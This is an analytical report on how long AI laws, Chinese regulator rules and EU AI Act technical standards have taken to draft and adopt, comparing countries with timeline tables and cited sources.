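The EU's AI Act took 38 months from proposal to signature. Vietnam passed an AI law in about two months and Japan in about three, while Brazil's Congress has been considering a bill since May 2023. The table covers seven countries and two Californian bills. It shows the number of completed months from the first formal proposal to the outcome or, for the two open cases, to November 2026.

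| Case | Proposal | Outcome | Months | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Draft for public comment, about October 2025 | Passed 10 December 2025 | About 2 | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | 28 February 2025 | Passed 28 May 2025 | 3 | Fully in force since 1 September 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | 7 | Dead |
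| California, SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 8 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Australia, mandatory guardrails | 5 September 2024 | Dropped 2 December 2025 | 14 | Abandoned |
| UK, frontier AI bill | 17 July 2024 | None | 28 | Never introduced |
| Canada, AI and Data Act | 16 June 2022 | Died 6 January 2025 | 30 | Dead |
| Brazil, bill 2338/2023 | 3 May 2023 | Passed by the Senate only, 10 December 2024 | 42 | Waiting for a vote in the Chamber of Deputies |
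| South Korea, AI Basic Act | July 2020 | Passed 26 December 2024 | 53 | In force since 22 January 2026, with fines suspended |

South Korea could also appear near the top of the table. Members of its National Assembly introduced the first AI bills in July 2020, but these lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The new Assembly received its first AI bill on 31 May 2024, merged it with 18 others and passed the combined bill less than seven months later. Counting only from May 2024 leaves out nearly four years in which members had already argued over much of the content.

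### Bills that ran out of time

Canada's AI and Data Act was part of a larger bill, C-27, the *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*. It would have required companies to reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems and prohibited making a system available if its use caused serious harm, according to openparliament.ca's summary of the bill. The House of Commons approved C-27 in principle on 24 April 2023 and sent it to committee. The committee was still reviewing it clause by clause on 6 January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended the session and stopped work on every unfinished bill, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

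The bill was already running out of time when prorogation killed it. After 20 months in committee, it still needed a final vote in the Commons and had to pass every stage in the Senate before an election that the law required by October 2025. The government had also planned to spend at least two years after passage writing the detailed regulations, so even if Parliament had passed the bill at the end of 2024, it would not have bound any company before the end of 2026.

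Canada's next attempt came 17 months later and was much narrower. The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots, Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. Companies would need protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, an advocate quoted in both stories, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how officials worked out the details.

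Senator Rodrigo Pacheco filed Brazil's AI bill on 3 May 2023, and the Senate passed it 19 months later. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists four senators as voting against it, although the law firm TozziniFreire calls the vote unanimous. The Senate then took 97 days to send the text to the Chamber of Deputies. Congresso em Foco reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had arranged for a special committee to start the next stage of debate on 20 May 2025, more than five months after the Senate's vote.

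The committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Motta and the deputy in charge of the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, then agreed on 19 May 2026 for the final report and 27 May for the vote. They missed both dates. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delays to political deadlock, disputed provisions and the election calendar. In June Ribeiro was still writing his report, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate before any vote, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that by mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. On 23 November the bill was still pending in the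 Chamber.

Elections have slowed the Brazilian bill but not killed it. The Chamber drops pending bills at the end of a legislature, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate, so the deputies who take office in February 2027 can continue with the same text. Local elections may also have delayed it. The Senate's record has no entry for the bill between 4 September and 4 November 2024, a period that included Brazil's mayoral elections. In Canada and South Korea, by contrast, bad timing meant that drafters had to start again.

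Companies in Brazil have still had to follow some AI rules, because regulators wrote their own under existing powers. The telecommunications agency adopted eight binding principles for AI in April 2025. In February 2026 the Federal Council of Medicine adopted a resolution that forbids AI systems to give diagnoses directly to patients, and it took effect that August. TozziniFreire presents these rules as a response to the lack of an AI law. Each set covers one industry, and nobody has yet written equivalent rules for employers that use AI to sort job applications.

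### Breadth and opposition

C-27 also contained a new privacy law and a tribunal to hear appeals under it, according to the *Bill C-27 summary* from ISED, the Canadian ministry in charge of the bill. A dispute over privacy could therefore delay the AI rules, and vice versa. The inclusion of AI rules surprised many people, and the government had done no significant consultation with industry or civil society beforehand, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

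The government consulted on the bill after publishing it. In September 2023 the minister told the committee that he would consider amending the privacy and AI parts, and two days later the committee passed a motion to obtain the draft amendments. The minister's follow-up letter on these changes (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023) is dated 28 November, 17 months after the government tabled the bill. Members therefore began their detailed study of a text that the minister intended to change. A few months of consultation in early 2022 would probably have saved more time than they took.

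The government has since separated the subjects. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that the government introduced its long-awaited privacy reform as a standalone bill in June 2026.

Brazil's bill is broad in a different way, because it covers copyright as well as risk. Witnesses at one Senate hearing in July 2024 included Google, the banking federation and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. Amendments in the Senate were numbered up to 244. By October 2026 the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The president's office had complicated matters in December 2025 by sending Congress a separate bill to set up the supervisory system that the main bill needs.

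Industry opposition is harder to separate from these troubles. *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026) describes a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies. Leitão says the companies aim to delay the vote as long as possible and then strip the bill of substance, leaving the difficult subjects to later regulation. This is one columnist's reading, and TozziniFreire's list of causes does not mention lobbying. But a dispute over "sensitive provisions" may well be the same lobbying, as described by a law firm that advises companies.

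California's two bills are easier to compare because the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols, build in a way to shut a model down and undergo yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Nobody outside his office can say how much the companies' opposition influenced the veto.

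SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it a year to the day after his veto, eight months after it was introduced and 19 months after SB 1047 was. Between the veto and the signing, experts Newsom had convened wrote the California report on frontier AI policy, which gave SB 53 a basis that SB 1047 had lacked.

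California's legislative calendar also speeds up decisions. Each year the legislature has a fixed deadline for passing bills, and the governor then has a few weeks to sign or veto them. A controversial bill can fail quickly, as SB 1047 did, and its author can introduce a different one a few months later. In Brazil, a bill can sit in the Chamber of Deputies for years without anyone having to vote against it.

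### Waiting, and deciding not to legislate

Australia's industry minister proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. After an election and a change of minister, the government published a National AI Plan in December 2025 that relied mainly on existing laws. The 14 months in the table are the time between the proposal and this change in policy. They can't be used to estimate how long an Australian AI law would take to pass, because ministers never put one before Parliament.

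In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the laws the British government intended to pass, ministers said they would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but they did not list a bill. In early 2025 they reportedly delayed the plan to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and by that summer they were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Of the cases here, this is the best evidence of a government waiting for another to act, though the motive may be more common than it looks because ministers seldom announce it.

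By October 2026 the UK government had moved from waiting to legislate on AI towards refusing to. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer at the firm CMS replied that Narayan was overstating this, since developers who train on unlicensed material risk a lawsuit but are not banned from training. Narayan's argument also has little bearing on the American-trained models that most people in Britain use.

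In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, set out ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models. The government had by then tried to get some powers of this kind more quickly by tabling a new clause for a cyber security bill already before Parliament (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

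Britain's missing frontier AI bill is a poor example of slow legislation, though it is often cited as one. A government with a large majority could have introduced the bill in any of those 28 months, so the delay reflects its priorities. This may not reassure anyone who hopes the state will be ready in time, but it does call for a different remedy. Starting earlier, which helps when a bill takes a long time to prepare, does nothing when ministers do not want it.

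### Whether the fast laws asked for little

If the quick laws were quick because they required little, they are weak evidence of how soon a government could impose serious duties. The next table lists each law's main duties, largest fines and time to pass, with the EU's AI Act for comparison.

| Law or bill | Months to passage or signature | Main duties on companies | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
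| Vietnam | About 2 | Classify systems by risk, assess high-risk ones, report serious incidents | Left to government decree |
| Japan | 3 | Cooperate with government measures | None |
| California, SB 53 | 8 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | 38 | Bans, duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
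| South Korea | 53, or 6 from the 2024 bills | Label AI output, manage the risks of "high-impact" AI | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed | Safety protocols, shutdown capability, outside audits | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations |
| Canada | Died | Assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems | C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue |
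| Brazil | Pending | Assess high-risk systems, respect the rights of people affected | R$50 million or 2% of revenue |

Japan's AI law sets up a government headquarters for AI policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it has no fines. The cabinet that proposed it lacked a majority in the lower house and needed opposition votes, which it got within weeks. A bill with heavy fines for companies would have been much harder to pass in that chamber.

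SB 53 also fits this pattern, though less neatly. Its duties are binding, but they apply to a handful of very large developers, several of which had already published their own safety frameworks. The three proposals outside Europe with the heaviest fines, SB 1047 and the Canadian and Brazilian bills, have not become law. The EU passed a law with heavier fines than any of these, but took more than three years to do so.

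Vietnam is the exception, because its law imposes real duties and the National Assembly still passed it about two months after the draft appeared. The Communist Party controls the Assembly, so the drafters had no organised opposition to win over. They could also draw on a digital technology law with AI provisions that the same Assembly had passed in June 2025. The Assembly left much of the detail, including the size of the fines, to later decrees. Companies with systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in health, education and finance. A country can therefore legislate fast either by keeping duties light or by having an unopposed government that postpones the details, though the second option is not open to most of the countries in the table.

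South Korea's AI law has binding duties and small fines, and its first year suggests that moving quickly left some of those duties unclear. The government put guidance before punishment that year, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, and suspended fines for at least the first 12 months. Eight months in, companies were still unsure when they had to label AI output and which systems counted as high-impact, despite detailed guidelines. The ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

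At a meeting in Seoul in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was still unclear who owed which duties, and that the law had too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The earliest possible fine is in January 2027, 78 months after the first Korean bill and about 31 months after the first bill introduced in the Assembly that passed the law. The EU's AI Act took 51 months to go from proposal to the first possible fine.

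### Counting the bills that did not pass

The four laws that passed took 2, 3, 8 and 53 months, a median of 5.5 months. Because this median covers only enacted laws, it may understate how long a country outside Europe can expect to take to legislate on AI.

Including the other five cases raises the median time to pass a law to 53 months, nearly ten times the median for the enacted laws alone. This treats the unfinished and abandoned proposals as censored cases. The share still without a law falls to 65% after eight months and stays there until South Korea's law passes at 53 months. All nine cases can be followed either to their end or for at least 28 months, and only three became law within that time. Leaving out Australia and Britain, whose governments chose not to legislate, does not change the median.

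That median depends on South Korea alone, so it would be a mistake to plan around it. If South Korea's time is counted afresh from May 2024, and the bills that lapsed that month are counted as a separate failure, the share of proposals without a law never falls below 58% and there is no median. The method also treats a bill vetoed by a governor far too favorably, so a simple count is safer. Four proposals became law, three failed and two remain open.

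Even that count leaves out obscure failures. The Brazilian Senate archived seven other AI bills, little known outside Brazil, on the day it passed bill 2338/2023. The oldest dated from 2019. Some of their content may have survived in the bill that replaced them, as happened with earlier bills in South Korea.

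## How China writes AI rules in months

China's legislature has not passed an AI law, but Chinese companies have had to follow AI rules since March 2022. Most of these rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator that is both a government agency and an organ of the Communist Party. The table shows five of the rules, with completed months counted from the public draft.

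| Rule | Public draft | Final text | In effect | Months from draft to final text | Months from draft to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 4 | 6 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 9 | 11 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | About 3 | About 4 |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2024 | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | About 6 | About 12 |
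| Human-like AI companions | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 3 | 6 |

The first rule covers the algorithms that choose what a news feed or shopping app shows, and lets users switch them off. "Deep synthesis" is a Chinese term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. The generative AI rule covers services such as chatbots, and the labelling rule requires visible notices and hidden markers on their output. The newest rule covers AI that imitates a human personality to keep up an emotional relationship with the user.

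The median time from public draft to effect is six months, whereas the EU's AI Act took 39 months just to enter into force. China is faster partly because it gives companies little time to prepare, about a month for the final generative AI rule and no more than six months for any of the five rules. The CAC is sometimes slower. Its facial recognition rule took about 22 months, from a draft in August 2023 to taking effect in June 2025.

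### Rules without a vote

All five are *departmental rules*, which are based on existing laws and need no vote in the legislature. The recommendation rule, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), cites the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The agency published its draft of the rule before two of these laws took effect.

The public had 30 days to comment, until 26 September 2021, according to *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. The CAC approved the rule at an internal meeting on 16 November, 51 days after comments closed. The industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator agreed to it, and all three issued it jointly with the CAC on 31 December.

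The text changed between the draft and the final rule. DigiChina's *Translation* of the final rule notes new protections for elderly users and a new article against using algorithms to restrict competitors, which probably reflects the market regulator's involvement. The CAC also dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory or biased user tags.

Much of the bargaining takes place before the public sees a draft. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how a bureau inside the CAC writes the text with help from academics, think tanks and companies. The bureau may consult more than a hundred experts on a single rule, some of whom draft passages. It then sends the text to the rest of the CAC and to other ministries, and the public draft appears only after those two rounds. Counting from the public draft therefore makes China look somewhat faster than it is, since in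 the EU most of the bargaining comes after the proposal is public.

Ministries can write rules quickly, but they can set only small fines. Under the companion rule, a company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if it has harmed someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). These maximums match the caps that the State Council, China's cabinet, set in 2021 for fines that ministries create in their own rules, and heavier fines require a higher form of law. Officials can also suspend a service, which a large company would fear much more than a $30,000 fine.

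### The algorithm registry

The recommendation rule also created a registry of algorithms, which has become one of the CAC's main tools for supervising AI companies. A company must file if its algorithm has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in Sheehan's translation. Many companies were unsure what this covered, and the first filings included search filters and apps that recommend parenting tips. The deep synthesis rule extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology for someone else's service (解, 任 and 周, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 2026).

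The company must file within ten working days of launching its service. It gives the algorithm's name and type, the form of the service and where it is used, and attaches its own assessment of the algorithm's security. The CAC's user manual for the registry, which Sheehan examined, also requires the company to disclose whether the input data includes biometric features or information about people's identity, and to list the datasets it used for training. The CAC publishes only a fraction of this information because of concerns about trade secrets.

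The registry's first public list appeared in August 2022, five months after the rule took effect and about a year after the draft. At that stage the registry was mainly a record, and officials probably could not have checked much of what they received. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials at a meeting.

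In 2023 filing became more like applying for a licence, although the generative AI rule did not formally change the procedure. Officials began to accept a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe enough, which they at first settled with each company individually. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body published draft tests for a model to pass before filing. Less than 4 per cent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 per cent of the model's answers to prompts on sensitive topics, including politics, race and gender, had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how often a model could refuse to answer.

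*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, for a total of 302. Singer and Sheehan interpret the faster pace as a sign that the CAC had grown confident it could control what language models tell people, but it may only mean that more companies applied. The count excludes rejected and pending applications, so it is a better measure of how many services were registered than of how strictly the CAC checks them.

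### How the generative AI draft changed in three months

The CAC's April 2023 draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and model outputs. Singer and Sheehan call this standard effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Large technology companies lobbied in private, including Baidu, which had released its Ernie Bot chatbot to a limited group of users a month before the draft.

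The CAC's final rule, published in July, adopted many of the experts' suggestions. It exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and it adds a section on supporting innovation, according to Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures*. The order of signatures is one measure of a ministry's influence in China, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed second of seven bodies, after the CAC.

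The weak economy helped the critics. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind American ones. Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders loosen their control of technology when they feel weak and tighten it when they feel strong. If so, the CAC rewrote the rule quickly because the government's priorities had changed, and a short comment period would not produce the same concessions when leaders felt more confident.

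The companion rule is a partial test of this, because China's leaders felt more confident about AI by then, though the economy was still weak. The comment period for the draft ran for 29 days, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). The draft could have covered almost any chatbot, and it required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on their conversations. In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan predicted in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the CAC would soften or remove the consent clause.

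It did so six weeks later. According to Latham & Watkins, the final rule requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information and excludes customer service, work assistants, education and other services without ongoing emotional interaction. However, the CAC became stricter on children. The draft would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's permission, but the final rule bans virtual partners and virtual family members for everyone under 18.

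### The years before the drafts

The table's short intervals leave out most of the work on the first two rules. Sheehan traces the recommendation rule back to December 2016, when the founder of ByteDance told a business magazine that his news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a rebuttal on 23 December. Over the next 16 months, regulators summoned the app's managers and then ordered app stores to block downloads for three weeks.

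In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee, which studied recommendation algorithms and deepfakes and drafted requirements for them. The CAC issued two cruder rules late that year. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put both subjects on its list of internet issues that needed legislation, and the first draft followed eight months later.

| Starting point | Recommendation rule in effect | Deep synthesis rule in effect |
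|---|---|---|
| First public controversy (December 2016; February 2019) | 62 months | About 47 months |
| Party calls for legislation (December 2020) | About 14 months | About 25 months |
| Public draft (August 2021; January 2022) | 6 months | 11 months |

The deep synthesis rule began with a controversy over a video in which someone had swapped one actress's face for another's. A viral video or newspaper editorial is too early a starting point for measuring build time, because nobody had yet proposed a rule. The party's list of December 2020 is a better one, because it was an official announcement that legislation on these two subjects would come. The rules took one to two years from that date, which is still fast.

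The generative AI rule is the best evidence that China can respond quickly to something new. It took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release, while the EU's duties on general-purpose models took 32 months. However, the CAC had signed the deep synthesis rule, which already covered software that generates text, five days before ChatGPT came out. It also had a working registry and officials who had spent years dealing with AI companies. The earlier rules took longer partly because the CAC had to build all this first.

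### The AI law that nobody has passed

China is much slower when it tries to pass a statute. On 6 June 2023 the State Council put a draft AI law on its list of bills to prepare for the legislature, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*. Geopolitechs (2024) reported that the bill was on the list again in 2024, as a preparatory project. It moved no higher in the May 2025 plan, according to Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025).

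By then the legislature had become less keen on a comprehensive AI law. Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of one of its committees, told a Beijing forum that the subject needed more research and that such a law was not immediately urgent, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). That October, lawmakers considered a smaller step, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that would add provisions on AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety, Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reported.

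In 2026 the government began pushing for faster work on an AI law, but the legislature kept to its existing schedule. In March the justice minister promised faster research on AI legislation, and in May the State Council's annual plan called for faster work on a comprehensive law. The legislature's plan, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 34 bills to review during the year, none of them about AI. It includes "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" only among the subjects still being researched and drafted, which the committee will review if circumstances allow.

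On 3 November 2026, a planning agency official promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI. Forty months had passed since the AI bill first appeared in the State Council's plan, slightly longer than the EU took to go from a complete draft to a law in force.

The law has not yet passed, so the total time it will take is unknown, and the delay was at least partly deliberate. Singer and Sheehan report that China put off the law during its push for growth and chose to amend its existing rules gradually. The departmental rules probably made waiting easier, since the CAC could deal with each new product as it appeared. Other governments could copy this method if their ministries already have broad powers over online services. A government without such powers would have to pass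 a statute first, and China has been no faster than Europe on AI statutes.

### Whether speed cost quality

Sheehan describes a pattern in which Chinese regulators rush out a rule, find it inadequate and issue another. He thinks this is often intentional, because it lets them see which measures work. Labelling of AI content is an example. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded in Apple's Chinese app store, and within about three months the CAC had issued a rule requiring conspicuous labels on fake video and audio. The rule was vague about which applications it covered and what the labels should look like. Regulators tried again with the deep synthesis rule in 2023, and a technical standard clarified it later that year. Companies got a dedicated labelling rule with a matching national standard only in September 2025, nearly six years after the first attempt.

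Other provisions had little effect until a later rule replaced them. The 2023 generative AI rule required companies to combat addiction, but Singer and Sheehan found no details on how to do so and no enforcement. Detailed duties on AI addiction took effect 35 months later, with the companion rule in July 2026. The recommendation rule's requirement that companies "actively transmit positive energy" was too vague to enforce.

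Some early provisions changed how companies behaved. Platforms added a switch to turn off recommendations. China's two largest food delivery companies reported loosening the delivery times their algorithms set, after the recommendation rule required them to protect workers' rights. Sheehan adds that anecdotal evidence still points to gruelling conditions for the drivers, so the change may have done little to help them.

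The legal scholar Zhang (2024) is more critical, arguing that measures such as the generative AI rule offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal support for the industry. This seems at odds with the compliance burden, which Singer and Sheehan consider perhaps the highest in the world, but both can be true if the burden falls mostly on political content. Specialised CAC teams audited how models answered politically sensitive questions, while the clause on addiction went unenforced. A government that cared more about addiction could have used the same enforcement system to address it, so this failure owes more to the CAC's priorities than to its speed.

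Speed is a likelier cause of the missing technical detail. The generative AI rule was the fastest of the five, and companies waited several more months for the document that explained how to test their data and models. The labelling rule took about three times as long, and its technical standard took effect on the same day as the rule. Two rules are a small sample, but Chinese policy experts drew the same lesson and praised the labelling rule's timing as a "pioneering breakthrough". The standards committee called for proposals for a standard to match the companion rule while the CAC was still revising that rule's draft.

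## Writing technical standards

In Europe, as in China, work on AI standards began while the rule they were meant to support was still a draft. The European Commission requested them on 22 May 2023, almost 14 months before the EU published the AI Act, and wanted them by April 2025. The first gained legal effect on 14 October 2026. The others were still unfinished, and lawmakers had already postponed the Act's high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready.

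### How Europe makes a standard

The Commission starts with a *standardisation request*, a formal decision that lists the subjects it wants the standards to cover. It sent the AI request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They could have refused the request, but they accepted it. They had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act.

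Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the text. They join through their national standards bodies, and the committee does not pay them, so most need an employer or a grant to fund their time. They comment on a draft, and its editor proposes an answer to each comment. An expert who dislikes the answer can file a "reconsideration request", which the group must discuss. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that Commission officials attend as observers without a vote and explain what the Act requires.

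Once a working group has agreed on a draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. The national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and send comments, and anyone in a member country can comment through them. A draft needs the support of enough national bodies, representing enough of the population. The working group then revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final version.

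CEN and CENELEC publish the approved standard, but publication has no legal effect under the Act. Commission staff first compare the text with the Act's requirements. Their checklist includes whether others could reproduce the standard's tests and whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and companies that follow it gain the presumption of conformity. An authority that doubts such a company's compliance then has to disprove it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

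For the AI standards, the Commission also checks each draft before the public enquiry. This adds a step, but it makes the Commission less likely to reject a text that the national bodies have already approved.

### Where the 41 months went

The first standard to be completed was EN 18286, on quality management. It describes the procedures an AI provider needs for assigning responsibilities, testing systems, keeping records and monitoring products after sale. The table combines dates from the Commission's request, Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Digital Policy Alert, and the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21.

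| Stage of EN 18286 | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to agreed draft | 22 May 2023 | 14 October 2025 | 876 |
| Preparation for enquiry | 14 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 16 |
| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 84 |
| Revision and formal vote | 22 January 2026 | 11 June 2026 | 140 |
| Publication, Commission assessment and citation | 11 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 125 |
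| Total | 22 May 2023 | 14 October 2026 | 1,241 |

Drafting took 71 per cent of the time. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026, and BSI, the British standards body, announced it on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The European Parliament's timeline gives October as the publication date, but that is the month of the citation.

The drafting figure is somewhat unfair to the committee, because politicians were still rewriting the law during the first year of its work. But even counted from the Act's publication on 12 July 2024, the standard took 27 months to reach citation, ten weeks too late for the original start of the high-risk duties on 2 August 2026.

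JTC 21's secretariat explained the delay to national governments in a September 2025 presentation, published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. According to ETUC, Commission officials told the committee two months later that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations can be true. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for that meeting, but few people anywhere understand both machine learning and how to draft standards.

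A committee that works by consensus tries to resolve objections rather than outvote the objectors, so every objection takes up meeting time. The group writing the risk management standard had more than 400 reconsideration requests to work through. The standards must also fit together. For example, a logging standard has to require records of the events that a risk management system needs. JTC 21 set up a separate forum to look for gaps and contradictions between drafts.

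A draft standard can fail at public enquiry even after its working group has approved it. The experts approved the draft of EN 18286 unanimously in October 2025. At the public enquiry, it failed both the count of national bodies and the population test, and it drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the remaining disputes, and the revised text passed in June.

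### Missed deadlines and shortcuts

CEN and CENELEC warned the European Commission of significant delays in September 2024, seven months before the first deadline. After that deadline passed, the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final Act. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), set a deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days away. The secretariat's presentation to governments incorrectly gave the deadline as August 2026, which would have been more realistic. CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline as well.

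On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped their joint AI committee, JTC 21, from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The committee had also been working on other subjects, and in 2026 it published a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists while the risk management standard was still unfinished.

Two weeks later the boards adopted what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft won approval at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.

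Some of JTC 21's experts objected, and its chair drew up a plan to address their concerns. In its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN-CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see every draft and the public could still comment. But when the formal vote is skipped, the committee doesn't address the enquiry comments until the next edition. Companies could therefore gain a presumption of conformity by following a standard with known faults.

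EN 18286 could not use the shortcut, because a draft that fails at enquiry still needs a formal vote. Other drafts also fell behind the new schedule. In December 2025, JTC 21 expected to open the enquiry on its draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight on 23 January 2026. By July it had split that draft into three, and only the part on logging was open for comment, until 20 August.

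### The standards still to come

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. By October 2026 only one area had a cited standard. The next table shows where the drafts stood in July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). EN 18286 was cited 265 days after its enquiry closed, and the last column applies the same interval to the other drafts.

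| Area | Draft | Position in July 2026 | Citation at the pace of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Approved | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry until 30 July | April 2027 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry until 30 July | April 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry until 20 August | May 2027 |
| Datasets, including bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September | August or September 2027 |
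| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development | Too early to project |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development | Too early to project |
| Accuracy and robustness (two areas) | Several, including prEN 18281 on computer vision | Computer vision enquiry closed, comments under review | Too early to project |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development | Too early to project |

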